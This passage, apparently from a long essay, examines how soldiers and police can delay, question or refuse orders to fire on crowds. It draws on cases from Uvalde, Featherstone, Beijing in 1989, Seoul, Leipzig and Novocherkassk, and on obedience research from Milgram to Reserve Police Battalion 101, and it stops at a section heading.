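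The delay probably lasted so long partly because nobody took charge. Nearly 400 officers came to the school, according to The Independent's *Uvalde officer's acquittal shifts focus to the next case over police response*. Many did not know who was in command. Some thought the gunman was dead, or that other officers were in the room with him. An officer in the corridor could easily assume somebody had a good reason for the wait.

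Prosecutors have charged only two of them. A jury acquitted one, Adrian Gonzales, who was among the first officers to arrive, in January 2026. His lawyer argued that a conviction would make police even more hesitant, according to CBS News' *Former Uvalde school police officer Adrian Gonzales acquitted of all charges*. The other, school police chief Pete Arredondo, negotiated with a gunman he considered contained. He has pleaded not guilty and says he followed his training and did not regard himself as the commander, according to WHIO's *Former Uvalde school police chief set to appear in court*. His trial is due to begin in February 2027.

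### The hour under the Riot Act

Many people in Britain used to believe that the law set a fixed waiting period, which might seem to spare officers these judgments. *The Riot Act*, in force from 1715, let a magistrate read a proclamation ordering a riotous crowd of twelve or more to go home. If twelve or more were still there an hour later, they had committed a crime punishable by death. Officials and their helpers could then arrest or disperse them, and the Act protected anyone who killed a rioter in the process.

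Magistrates, soldiers and rioters took this to mean that troops could do nothing until a magistrate had read the Act, and many thought the troops then had to wait out the hour. Some even believed the first two volleys after that had to be blanks, according to The Spectator's *The Law of Riot* (1893). In *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, the jurist A. V. Dicey called it a "gross error" to think that the authorities had to wait for a riot or for the reading of the Act. The ordinary law already required magistrates, police and citizens to disperse an unlawful assembly, by force if necessary. Dicey blamed the mistake for leaving London under a mob's control for days during the Gordon Riots of 1780.

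In September 1893, a small party of soldiers under a Captain Barker faced about 2,000 people at a colliery near Featherstone, in Yorkshire. Some of the crowd were throwing stones and setting fire to the buildings. A magistrate appealed to the crowd six or seven times and read the Riot Act, which gave them an hour to disperse. The soldiers fired before the hour was up. According to a local member of parliament's speech in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, they killed two innocent men and wounded six others.

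The official inquiry found the shooting lawful. It held that it did not matter that the hour was not yet up, because the soldiers' ordinary duty to prevent serious crime continued throughout. They had to show only that they had fired out of necessity and with reasonable care. An officer was answerable for firing unnecessarily or for failing to fire when he had to, whether or not a magistrate had given an order. Modern policing rules would not have let the soldiers fire to save a colliery.

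Featherstone also shows that waiting can leave soldiers with worse choices. According to a question in Hansard, the inquiry thought the small size of the force had perhaps made killing necessary, and it suggested looking into less dangerous weapons for riots. Half of the original force had gone to another colliery. The Spectator thought a bayonet charge earlier in the day might have prevented any deaths. A bayonet charge is still violent, but using milder force early can sometimes make lethal force unnecessary later.

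A fixed hour gives people time to hear the order and get away, and lets tempers cool. But an hour is far too long if rioters are setting fire to a house with a family inside. It can also be too short, because people sitting quietly in the road after sixty-one minutes are no more dangerous than they were after fifty-nine. The Act offered the most protection to those who killed once the hour was up, whether or not the danger had grown. The ten-minute deadline in the square has the same fault.

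The Spectator opposed fixed rules for a related reason. It argued that rioters would learn what they could safely do, and that soldiers might feel that certain acts "delivered the mob into their hands". It preferred three bugle blasts and an explicit warning that the troops were about to fire.

### Deciding whether to wait longer

Waiting is more likely to help if the lieutenant can say what he expects to find out, how, and what he would do differently as a result. It also helps if his soldiers have cover or can step back, since the man then has fewer people within easy reach. The danger may pass on its own if the crowd is drifting home or listening to somebody it trusts. If the danger is only a rumour about what will happen tomorrow, there is usually time to check it. Delay can also give superiors a chance to reconsider, as General Xu seems to have hoped in 1989.

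Waiting longer will not help once somebody is killing people and the soldiers could stop him. Waiting is also harder to justify if wounded people can't reach a doctor, or if nobody is using the time to gather information, talk to people or bring up better equipment. If the soldiers are slowly being surrounded, they may need to move back or use milder force before shooting is their only option.

The lieutenant should decide in advance what would end the delay. He could tell his marksman to keep watching the man, shoot if the man raises a weapon at anyone, and lower the rifle if the object turns out to be a phone. At Uvalde, the shot at 11:44 should have ended the wait, but the police waited for another hour.

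## What a person under orders can do short of firing

A lieutenant who decides to wait still has someone on the radio expecting an answer. His options range from asking what the order means to standing between the rifles and the crowd. The milder responses put him at less risk, and they sometimes work better, because a commander with doubts can quietly drop an order more easily than he can ignore a mutiny. But they also leave the commander free to insist on the order.

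### Asking, objecting and proposing something else

Asking what an order means can force a superior to say something he would rather leave vague. "Do you want me to shoot people who are sitting down?" is an awkward question to answer on a recorded channel. Asking it carries little risk, and any officer can defend having done so. But a vague question may get a vague answer, such as the "necessary force" of the radio message in Kathmandu. Asking won't help if the superior has made up his mind and is willing to say so.

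An officer who objects can tell headquarters what he sees and why he thinks the order is wrong. This may change the mind of a superior who is badly informed. A well-informed superior mainly learns from the objection that the officer is unreliable, and may replace him.

Asking for the order in writing, or from a higher authority, tests whether anybody will take responsibility for it. But the higher authority may confirm it. In 1962 General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet army in the North Caucasus, strongly opposed using troops against strikers in Novocherkassk, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Forgotten Hero*. He gave way when the defence minister ordered him directly. Anyone who asks for confirmation should decide beforehand what to do if it comes, because confirmation does not make an unlawful order lawful.

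A person under orders can propose a way to achieve a superior's aim without killing. An officer who says "I can have the road open in an hour if you send me shields" is easier to agree with than one who only says no. This fails when killing is itself the aim, as it largely was for General Dyer at Amritsar.

### General Xu's objections

General Xu Qinxian tried all of these at a single meeting on 18 May 1989. The fullest published record of his trial is China Digital Times' *1989年徐勤先违抗戒严命令案庭审实录* (2025), a Chinese transcript of the leaked recording. The editors used AI to help prepare it and warn that it may contain errors.

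Xu's superiors told him to bring 15,000 soldiers and at least 200 armoured vehicles into Beijing. His handwritten notes of the meeting also record an instruction to try to avoid shooting or killing anyone. Xu first asked what the orders meant by "other weapons" besides rifles and pistols, which turned out to be machine guns.

Xu then said he disagreed. He had already sent troops into Beijing three times that spring, without guns. People had blocked their trucks and spat at them, but no blood had been shed. He thought that if soldiers came back with machine guns and armoured vehicles while the public was so angry, they were bound to shed blood. He asked whom they were supposed to hit when good people and bad people were mixed together, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. His superiors said they would all share the responsibility. Xu replied that the person directly in charge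 would still get the blame.

By his own account, Xu also proposed an alternative. He said the police and the Beijing garrison should be enough, and that if the leaders insisted on using the field army, they should keep it outside the city as a deterrent. None of the other generals mentioned this proposal in their testimony, as Xu pointed out to the court. Xu had an obvious reason to sound constructive, but the other generals also had reasons to remember only his defiance.

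Towards the end of the meeting Xu asked for a written order, so that somebody could check it later if there was trouble. One of his superiors answered that in wartime, too, written orders often came after spoken ones, and Xu accepted this. Superiors can easily defeat such a request by putting off the written order, because the troops may have moved before it arrives.

After Xu failed to change the order, he passed it on by telephone to Wang Fuyi, the political commissar who represented the Communist Party in his army's command. He told Wang he did not want to take part.

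### Two versions of the trial

Human Rights in China published an English version that is titled as a full transcript but is much shorter than the Chinese one. The two versions differ on whether Xu refused any deployment or only an armed one. In the English indictment, he says he cannot carry out such a task "regardless of the weapons", while in the Chinese he says he cannot carry it out with weapons.

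The Chinese wording is probably right. It fits his record of sending unarmed troops, and the English version uses similar words when it quotes testimony from one of his superiors.

The English version also leaves out Xu's request for a written order. According to that version, he still refused to take part after Wu Yunzhong, a deputy political commissar, visited him in hospital on 19 May, but in the Chinese version Wu testifies that Xu agreed to go. The Chinese version is again more convincing, because Xu's lawyer argues in both versions that Xu later expressed willingness to join the operation.

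General Xu Qinxian probably had no written deployment order to sign, although Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) says he refused to sign one. The introduction to the Chinese transcript makes the same claim and adds that he objected because the order lacked a second leader's signature. But the region's head of operations testified that there was no written order. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) also cites Wu Renhua, a historian of the 1989 protests, who said the commanders gave the martial law orders orally.

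### What Xu's army did without him

When Xu agreed to rejoin his army, he asked for someone to explain the mission to the troops and for precautions against road accidents. By Wu's account, he also asked that individual soldiers not carry weapons and ammunition. Wang remembered this last request as being about preventing theft. If Wu was right, granting it might have saved many lives, but Xu could no longer insist on it because the regional command had already told his colleagues to cut off contact with him.

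One of Xu's deputies testified that Xu's absence had not affected the army's preparations and that its forward headquarters reached Beijing three hours early. The public did far more than Xu to delay the troops. More than 1,500 students lay down in front of them as they left their base, and crowds stopped one division in the suburbs. Thousands of people blocked other convoys with their bodies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Declares Partial Martial Law After Protesters Turn Away Troops* (1989).

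Two weeks later the army went in under a new commander. The New York Times describes its advance as notoriously bloody and says the troops shot bystanders as well as people who resisted.

Xu's refusal kept him out of the massacre but didn't prevent it. Standing aside is honest and spares a person from taking part in a crime, but it gives up whatever control he had. Perhaps Xu could have saved people by staying and keeping the ammunition locked in the trucks. Or he might have ended up in central Beijing with his superiors watching him and his soldiers already firing.

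### Going slowly in Seoul

An officer can delay without openly defying his superiors by carrying out an order slowly. He can check his maps, wait for the last truck, or report that he needs more men. This works best if something is about to make the order pointless. Otherwise, his superiors will eventually notice the delay.

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. Soldiers landed at parliament by helicopter and tried to storm the chamber, as Regan, Seo and Bae describe. The constitution lets parliament end martial law by a majority vote, so even a short delay by the soldiers could give lawmakers time to vote. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end it. There were no casualties, according to AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026).

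The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that the lawmakers could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their tasks passively.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command was one of the officers who held back. He testified that his commander had ordered him to send men into the building and drag out the lawmakers. Cho said he asked the commander to reconsider and to consult the head of the special forces. He also told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to parliament. Yoon's lawyers challenged his account. If it is accurate, he objected to the order and delayed part of the operation within a few hours, without announcing a mutiny.

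The criminal courts have focused on those who sent the troops. In January 2026, a court convicted the former prime minister and held that the deployment was an unlawful use of force, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* (2026). The next month, the same court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It also convicted five former military and police officials, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

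The soldiers in Seoul were ordered to take over the parliament building and remove people from it, so their conduct is weaker evidence of how they would have responded to an order to shoot. They moved slowly, but they did go, and they might have spent the next day enforcing martial law if lawmakers had not managed to get inside and vote.

### Carrying out only part of an order

A subordinate can sometimes carry out the harmless part of an order and leave out the rest. If his orders are to surround a building and shoot anyone who comes out, he can surround it and arrest them instead. He looks obedient, and his superior may be content with the result.

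Carrying out only the harmless part of an order can still help someone else kill. A platoon that blocks the exits from a square and then refuses to shoot has trapped the crowd for the next platoon, which may fire. Before carrying out part of an order, an officer should consider how other units might use what he does. In the square, he could send soldiers to keep the side streets open, which would help clear the square and let people escape if shooting started.

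Soldiers who don't want to kill anyone often fire over people's heads, which is dangerous. A rifle bullet that passes over the front of a crowd may hit somebody at an upstairs window, on a slope, or several streets away. People may panic and crush each other. Soldiers further along the line, who hear shots but can't see who fired, may think they are under attack. At Kent State, some guardsmen fired into the air while others were firing into the crowd.

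Shots in the air can also make later shots more likely. If nobody is hit, the crowd may conclude the soldiers are bluffing, and the officer may feel he has no warnings left. In the Rampura district of Dhaka in 2024, soldiers fired warning shots and then aimed at people.

A conscript whose officer might shoot him for refusing to fire may save both his own life and someone else's by aiming into an earth bank where nobody is standing. That gives him a reason to miss deliberately, but it doesn't give an officer with other choices a reason to order a volley over the crowd.

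### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

In Leipzig, East Germany, the security forces had prepared to break up a demonstration but let it pass. The government had openly threatened to use firearms, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*. Some 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting, and at least 70,000 people marched.

German History in Documents and Images' *Triumph der Gewaltlosigkeit in Leipzig* leaves open whether anybody had ordered the forces to shoot that day. It quotes a secret order that the country's leader, Erich Honecker, issued on 26 September. He told the security forces to prevent expected riots from the outset and to act offensively against "hostile actions". He did not mention shooting, but a local commander could easily have read his order as permission to shoot.

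That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur called three local Communist Party officials to his home, along with a church official and a writer. He warned that shots into the crowd could start a civil war. By half past four they had agreed on a statement calling for calm and promising dialogue, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Leipzig radio broadcast it, and churches read it out.

When the march began, the police found they could not push so many people off the ring road around the city centre. The Leipzig police chief suggested a retreat. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in Leipzig, was in charge of the operation. He ordered the forces to take no active steps against the marchers unless they attacked people or buildings or engaged in activity hostile to the state, according to Chronik der Mauer, a German history website. The marchers did not attack anyone.

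Hackenberg also sought confirmation from Berlin. Museum in der Runden Ecke says nobody could reach Honecker by telephone, so Hackenberg cancelled the operation on his own authority, and the forces withdrew at 6:35 p.m. Chronik der Mauer says he asked Egon Krenz, the senior party official in charge of security, whether to break up the march at the main station as planned, but events made the question moot. Hackenberg may well have tried both men. Krenz's supporters later credited him with the peaceful outcome, a claim people were already disputing in 1989. On either account of the calls, Hackenberg seems to have made the decisive choice.

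The forces had good practical reasons to retreat, since the marchers outnumbered them by almost nine to one and stayed peaceful. But governments have shot at large, peaceful crowds before. It also mattered that Hackenberg did not treat Berlin's silence as permission to attack. Someone who asks for confirmation can save lives by holding fire until the answer arrives.

### Novocherkassk, 2 June 1962

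General Matvei Shaposhnikov refused much more directly. Workers at a locomotive factory in Novocherkassk had gone on strike after the Soviet government raised meat and dairy prices. Several thousand people marched towards the party headquarters in the centre of town. Shaposhnikov was waiting at a bridge with tanks, under orders to fire into the crowd if it did not disperse.

He refused to give the command. CounterPunch's *Letter From Crimea* (2022) reports that he said, in effect, that he saw no enemy there for his tanks to attack. According to The Moscow Times, his refusal prevented hundreds of deaths, since the marchers did not believe the soldiers would fire and would not have turned back in time.

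The marchers crossed the bridge and went on to the party headquarters, which other troops surrounded. A general there warned the marchers to leave. They stayed, and after a warning volley troops opened fire. Siegelbaum, in *Novocherkassk Massacre*, puts the dead at 24 and adds that the courts later condemned seven people to death for their part in the protest. Later accounts mostly attribute the killing to interior ministry troops rather than the army. The Soviet defence ministry's records remain closed, so most of what is known about the army's part comes from officers who were there and had reasons to protect their reputations.

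Shaposhnikov probably saved lives at the bridge. He could not save the people shot at the headquarters, because he didn't command the soldiers who fired there. It would be unfair to blame him for letting the marchers through, since stopping them would have meant killing people at the bridge, and the men who later shot them could also have refused.

### Open refusal and hidden non-compliance

A soldier can also avoid firing without saying that he is refusing. He can aim to miss, claim that his rifle has jammed, or deliberately lose radio contact. This is safer for him than refusing openly, because a prosecutor will find it hard to prove that he did it on purpose.

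Superiors and comrades learn less from quiet evasion than from open refusal. A commander who hears that a vehicle has broken down may send another, but if he hears that a respected captain considers the order criminal, he has at least some reason to think again. Ten soldiers may all be aiming high, each believing that he is the only one with doubts, while an eleventh fires into the crowd because he thinks everyone else is doing so. Open refusal can show them that they are not alone.

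Superiors can also hide an open refusal. Wang wrote down Xu's words during their telephone call and later blotted them out with ink. He said he feared the words might leak or damage the soldiers' morale.

Hidden non-compliance has one advantage besides safety, and Xu's defence lawyers explained it neatly in China Digital Times's transcript. They described three ways in which a commander can fail to carry out an order:

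- He passes the order on and openly says that he will not take part himself.
- He pretends to obey while using his position to obstruct his unit.
- He withholds the order and keeps his unit from carrying it out.

The lawyers called the first way the mildest because superiors find out at once and can appoint somebody else. They considered the second more serious because superiors find out late, and the third the most serious. The prosecutor replied that Xu had received the order as an army commander and could not disobey it as a private individual.

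The lawyers ranked conduct by how much it harmed the operation. Ranking it by how well it protects the people in the crowd nearly reverses the order. The conduct that is easiest to defend in court may protect them least, because it gives the commanders time to find a replacement.

A soldier who expects to be replaced at once may save more people by quietly obstructing the order than by announcing his refusal. If his comrades are wavering and can hear him, speaking up will often be better. Deception is risky even when it saves lives, because an army can't function if officers regularly pretend to obey, and the same habit may later help a general undermine a lawful government. Deception is easiest to justify when the order is plainly criminal and openly refusing it would be useless or suicidal.

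### Reporting and protecting people

Someone who has refused can still try to stop others by reporting the order to a more senior commander, a military lawyer, a prosecutor or, if these fail, the public. A report is most useful while the killing is still happening. At My Lai, Hugh Thompson's report led his superiors to order a ceasefire. A later report may help to punish the killers or prevent another massacre. Reporting up the chain of command won't work if the person who receives the report gave the order.

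In the years after Novocherkassk, Shaposhnikov tried to tell people outside the army about the massacre by sending anonymous letters to Soviet writers. The secret police traced the letters to him, and the Communist Party expelled him. The public learned little about the shooting until the late 1980s.

A person who intends to report an order should write down the time, the exact words and the name of whoever gave it. At Xu's trial, witnesses disagreed about what he had said less than a year earlier, and he had made no record of his own objections.

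Protecting the victims is the most dangerous response. It can mean leading people out through a side street, carrying the wounded to an ambulance, or standing in front of a rifle. Few people have a helicopter crew to back them up, as Thompson did, and a soldier who points his weapon at his comrades may start a fight in which more civilians die. Opening an escape route is usually safer, and a soldier can often do it before anyone starts shooting.

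### When one refusal is enough

A refusal is most likely to prevent killing if nobody else is ready to carry out the order. Hackenberg controlled the operation in Leipzig, so his decision held back all the forces there. Shaposhnikov controlled the tanks at the bridge but not the troops at the party headquarters. Xu commanded thousands of men, but he refused early, told his superiors and left the rest of his command in place. His superiors had two weeks to find a way to carry out the order without him.

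Rank helps mainly by determining how many weapons a person can keep from firing. A rifleman who refuses to fire can be sure of stopping only his own, but a lieutenant may stop thirty if his soldiers follow him and his captain isn't nearby.

Delay can help or hurt. It helped the soldiers who moved slowly in Seoul, because parliament could end the emergency that night. In Beijing, the leaders were determined to clear the streets and used the extra time to bring in more troops. An early refusal can still be worthwhile, because the person who refuses cannot know how his superiors will react. Xu's hope that they would reconsider was reasonable in mid-May.

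Someone who expects to be replaced should think about who will get the order next, and whether he can warn that person.

### The lieutenant's ten minutes

The lieutenant already has enough reason to refuse the order to clear the square with live fire. He should not pass it to his soldiers while he argues about it. Xu passed on an order to move, but soldiers may carry out an order to shoot within seconds. The lieutenant should first tell the platoon that nobody is to fire without his command, except to stop somebody who is about to kill. His marksman can keep watching the man with the supposed gun.

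He can then ask headquarters to confirm that it wants him to shoot people who are not attacking anyone, and ask who gave the order. He should describe what he can see and suggest an alternative, such as moving the platoon back fifty metres, opening the street on the far side of the square, and using a loudspeaker to tell people how to leave. If headquarters wants police with shields, he can hold his position until they arrive.

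If headquarters agrees or stops answering, he should carry on with the safer plan. The plan should not include firing over the crowd, because there are probably buildings around the square with people at the windows.

If headquarters repeats the order, he should say clearly that he will not carry it out. He should stay with the platoon unless somebody relieves him, since walking away would leave the decision to whoever is next in rank. If a captain comes to take over, the lieutenant should tell him, loudly enough for the soldiers to hear, that the people in the square are not attacking anyone and that the order to shoot them is unlawful. The captain and the soldiers will then find it harder to claim that they did not know.

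A private has fewer choices, but if the captain shouts "Fire!", he can ask "At whom?" and keep his rifle pointed at the ground while he waits for an answer.

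## Why people under orders fire, and what training changes

A lieutenant can decide to refuse an order and still give way when he hears it again over the radio, and his soldiers can fire without any order. Most people expect better of themselves and of others. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told fourteen Yale students about an experiment in which a stern man in a technician's coat would tell volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The students predicted, on average, that about one volunteer in a hundred would give the strongest shock. When Milgram ran the experiment, 26 of the 40 volunteers did.

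### Milgram's experiments

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited men aged 20 to 50 who thought they were helping with a study of memory. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher". The "learner", who was working for Milgram, sat strapped into a chair in the next room. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press a switch to give a shock 15 volts stronger than the last. The switches went up to 450 volts, past a label reading "Danger: Severe Shock". The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he went silent.

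If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Anyone who still refused could stop, but nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled or laughed nervously as they kept pressing the switches, so they were troubled by what they thought they were doing.

Milgram went on to run more than twenty versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, used his archived records to combine 21 of them. Altogether 323 of 740 participants, or 43.6%, went to 450 volts, but the versions differed enormously:

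| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The learner cries out from the next room (the usual baseline) | 25 of 40 |
| The participant has to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| The experimenter leaves and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
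| The participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |
| Somebody else presses the switch while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |

The last row is the most worrying for an army, because most of the people who take part in a shooting drive the trucks, work the radio or block the exits from the square, and do not pull a trigger.

When participants could choose the level themselves, almost none chose the highest, so it seems that few wanted to hurt anyone. A vague order might therefore be safer than a precise one if the soldier doesn't want to do harm, since he can decide that "necessary force" means very little. The police in Kathmandu, however, had been asking to shoot before they received their vague order.

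The experiments have serious weaknesses. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than his four prompts allowed, and some participants doubted that the shocks were real. When Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together, some famous results disappeared. For example, Milgram's move from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport made no reliable difference to obedience, although textbooks often say that people obeyed less there.

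### Would people still obey?

Nobody could now get permission to repeat Milgram's whole experiment, but Burger repeated part of it in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). In Milgram's version with a learner who complains of heart trouble, 79% of the people who continued after the learner's first protest, at 150 volts, went on to the end. Burger therefore stopped his 70 participants at that point and counted how many were ready to continue. The share was only slightly lower than in Milgram's experiment 45 years earlier.

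Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse, and to his surprise they obeyed just as often as the others. This counts against the hope that one soldier's refusal will change a platoon's mind. But in Milgram's experiment two people refused, both after the learner had demanded to be let out, while in Burger's only one did, and earlier, when there was less to object to. Perhaps participants see one early refusal as squeamishness but two later ones as a judgement about what is happening. Neither experiment had enough participants to settle this.

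### Obedience or belief in the cause

Milgram thought that a person under authority enters an "agentic state," in which he sees himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes and stops feeling responsible for the results.

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue instead that people do harm when they identify with an authority and believe in its goals. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam who combined Milgram's results.) Milgram's participants heard both the experimenter and the learner, and agonised over which of them to side with. They tended to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, and typically refused when he told them they had no choice, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were simply following orders.

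The later evidence for this view is mixed. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, told some people that an unpleasant online task would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science, expecting people to care more about neuroscience. The neuroscience group completed more of the task in two studies, but not in a third. An earlier test had asked present-day observers how far each version of Milgram's experiment would make them identify with the experimenter, and their answers closely tracked the obedience rates. *Shock Treatment* describes such ratings after the event as limited evidence, although it supports the theory, because Milgram never measured identification.

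*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) is more critical. It points out that obedience in one of Milgram's best-known versions was among the highest, even though experts thought participants would identify more with the learner. It also cites an experiment in which people obeyed just as readily when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test, which is hard to see as a noble cause.

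Both explanations could be true of different people, or of the same person at different moments, but they suggest different precautions. If Milgram is right, an army should keep reminding soldiers that they answer for each shot. If Haslam and Reicher are right, what an officer says in the briefing about the people in the square may matter more than the order itself.

### What orders do to the sense of responsibility

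People who say "I was only following orders" may be describing how it felt or trying to avoid blame, so researchers now prefer a measure that is harder to fake, as *Obedience induces agentic shifts* (2024) explains. When people press a button on purpose and hear a tone a moment later, they judge the gap to be shorter than when something else moves their finger. Psychologists treat the shorter estimate as a sign that people feel they caused the tone.

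Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, used this with volunteers who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agents gave the victims real, painful shocks, sometimes by choice and sometimes on the commander's orders. Agents showed a weaker sense of having caused the result when they were obeying, and so did commanders when they acted through someone else. Both seem to have felt less responsible, so responsibility didn't simply pass from one to the other. This fits the accounts of the Nepalese officials who each described giving a milder order than the one the police carried out.

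In a related 2020 study, Emilie Caspar and colleagues scanned people's brains as they gave shocks to another person, either by choice or under orders. Participants rated the shocks as less painful when they had obeyed an order, even though they knew the strength was the same. Brain regions that usually respond to other people's pain were also less active. If orders have the same effect outside the lab, a soldier told to fire may be less aware that the person in front of him can be hurt.

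That assumption is doubtful. Estimating a fraction of a second is very different from killing someone. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* also notes that the earlier experiments tested civilians, who may be used to more freedom than soldiers are.

### How much of this applies in a street

Milgram, in *Obedience to Authority*, called the differences between his laboratory and the Nazi period "enormous". His laboratory also differed greatly from a protest where soldiers are ordered to fire, and those differences could make soldiers either more or less likely to refuse than his volunteers. The experimenter assured participants that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, whereas soldiers know that bullets kill, so soldiers might refuse more readily. But Milgram's volunteers kept their $4.50 whatever they did, and never saw the experimenter again. A soldier who refuses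 may go to prison, and until then has to live with the men he let down.

We can't infer from the experiment that 65% of a platoon would fire. We can probably learn more by comparing versions of the experiment than from the percentages, because similar patterns appear outside the laboratory. By one account, Hackenberg called off the operation in Leipzig when he couldn't reach Honecker by telephone, much as people stopped giving shocks when the experimenter had left the room.

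Laboratory experiments also leave out the fear of a real confrontation. In a 2012 experiment by Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, police officers reacted to filmed suspects who either drew a gun or surrendered. In some trials a machine could fire small plastic bullets back at the officers, and in those trials they shot more often at suspects who were surrendering. Plastic bullets are much less frightening than a mob, so the effect may well be larger in a real riot.

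Contempt for the crowd can also make shooting easier. In a 1975 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, participants overheard a remark about the people they were about to punish with electric shocks. They gave much stronger shocks when the remark compared those people to animals than when it praised them as perceptive. They also gave stronger shocks when three participants set the level jointly, so that no one person was responsible. Before a protest, governments often both disparage the protesters and spread responsibility for any shooting across a group. The day before the Kent State shootings, the governor of Ohio called the protesters "the worst type of people that we harbor in America". The next day the shots came from a line of men, and nobody could easily tell whose bullet had hit whom.

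### Forward panic

Some shootings have very little to do with obedience. In *Violence* (2008), the sociologist Randall Collins argues that most people find it hard to attack somebody face to face. Tension and fear hold them back, and make them clumsy if they do fight. Two hostile groups can shout at each other for hours with little violence.

Collins calls one way this tension breaks "forward panic". The tension builds while each side waits for the other to attack. Then one side suddenly becomes weak because its members turn and run, fall over, or are trapped. Members of the stronger side rush at them and, keyed up and copying each other, keep hitting or firing long after the resistance has ended. One of Collins's examples is the 1991 beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police officers at the end of a car chase.

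If this is right, the most dangerous moment may come when the crowd starts to run, which is when an officer is likely to think the danger has passed. He should stop his soldiers from chasing people and give the crowd a way out that doesn't lead past the rifles. Kent State only partly fits the theory. The guardsmen had been under strain and fired together, but they were withdrawing, and most of the people they hit were far away.

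Collins relies heavily on photographs, videos and memoirs of violence that did happen. These are good for seeing how an attack unfolds, but they can't show how often people in the same emotional state calm down and go home.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The best evidence about people who could refuse a real order to kill comes from German-occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942, the roughly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 arrived at the village of Józefów. Most were middle-aged policemen from Hamburg. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was visibly upset as he told them to round up the village's Jews, send the men who could work to a camp, and shoot everyone else, including the children. He added that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

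About a dozen did. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning used statements that prosecutors took from 210 members of the battalion in the 1960s to reconstruct what happened next. More men dropped out after the shooting began. Some asked their sergeants for another job, and others hid or dawdled. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads got out of the task. The rest went on until they had killed about 1,500 people.

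Fear of punishment doesn't explain this. Trapp protected the men who stepped out, and Browning notes that no defendant in the postwar German trials could document a case of someone being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Browning puts more weight on conformity. The men had only moments to think, and anyone who stepped out was leaving a horrible job to his comrades. Most who did said they were too weak for it. Hardly any said it was wrong, since that would have accused everyone who stayed.

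Daniel Goldhagen, who read many of the same records, argued instead in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed because generations of German antisemitism had taught them that Jews deserved to die. He pointed to cruelty that nobody had ordered, and he distrusted the men's later claims of reluctance because those claims could help them in court. Browning replied that the battalion included a few men from Luxembourg, who had grown up outside that culture and seem to have behaved much like the rest, though the evidence about them is thin.

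Goldhagen is right that self-serving testimony should be treated with caution, and that orders don't explain cruelty beyond what was ordered. But most historians have found his single cause too simple. In particular, it doesn't easily explain why men who were sick and distressed at Józefów became efficient killers within months. Their beliefs about Jews can hardly have changed as much in that time as their habits obviously did.

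Judging by Józefów, few soldiers will accept an offer to opt out if an officer makes it suddenly, in front of everyone, just before the shooting. More men left when they could do it quietly. An officer who wants to know which of his soldiers would rather not take part should ask them individually before they set out.

### Rules, practice and colleagues who intervene

The simplest remedy is a clear rule on when to open fire. In August 1972 the New York police department restricted the situations in which its officers could shoot, and set up a board to review every shot. James Fyfe, a former New York police officer who became a criminologist, found that the number of officers firing their weapons fell by roughly 30% afterwards. He compared New York before and after the change, with no other city as a control, so other changes may account for some of the fall. The review board may also have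 mattered as much as the rule. Still, a rule is easy to introduce, and an officer can cite it when a superior wants him to go further.

The best evidence about questioning orders comes from hospitals. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone nurses and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were on their way to give it when an observer stopped them. Eleven years later Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug that nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The nurses in the second study knew enough to see the mistake and had somebody to ask, so they didn't need unusual courage. Soldiers who have practised asking "At whom?" in an exercise may find it easier to ask in a street, though nobody seems to have tested this with a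 real order to fire.

Many American police departments now require officers to stop a colleague who is using excessive force. New Orleans began training its police to do this in the mid-2010s, and other departments have copied the course. A rule alone may achieve little. Minneapolis already had one in May 2020, when Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck for about nine minutes and three other officers failed to stop him. Two of the three were new, and Chauvin was a senior officer who had trained recruits. The training is reasonable in principle, since other people's refusals had a large effect on obedience in Milgram's experiment, but there is still little direct evidence that it reduces killings.

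### Training police to slow down

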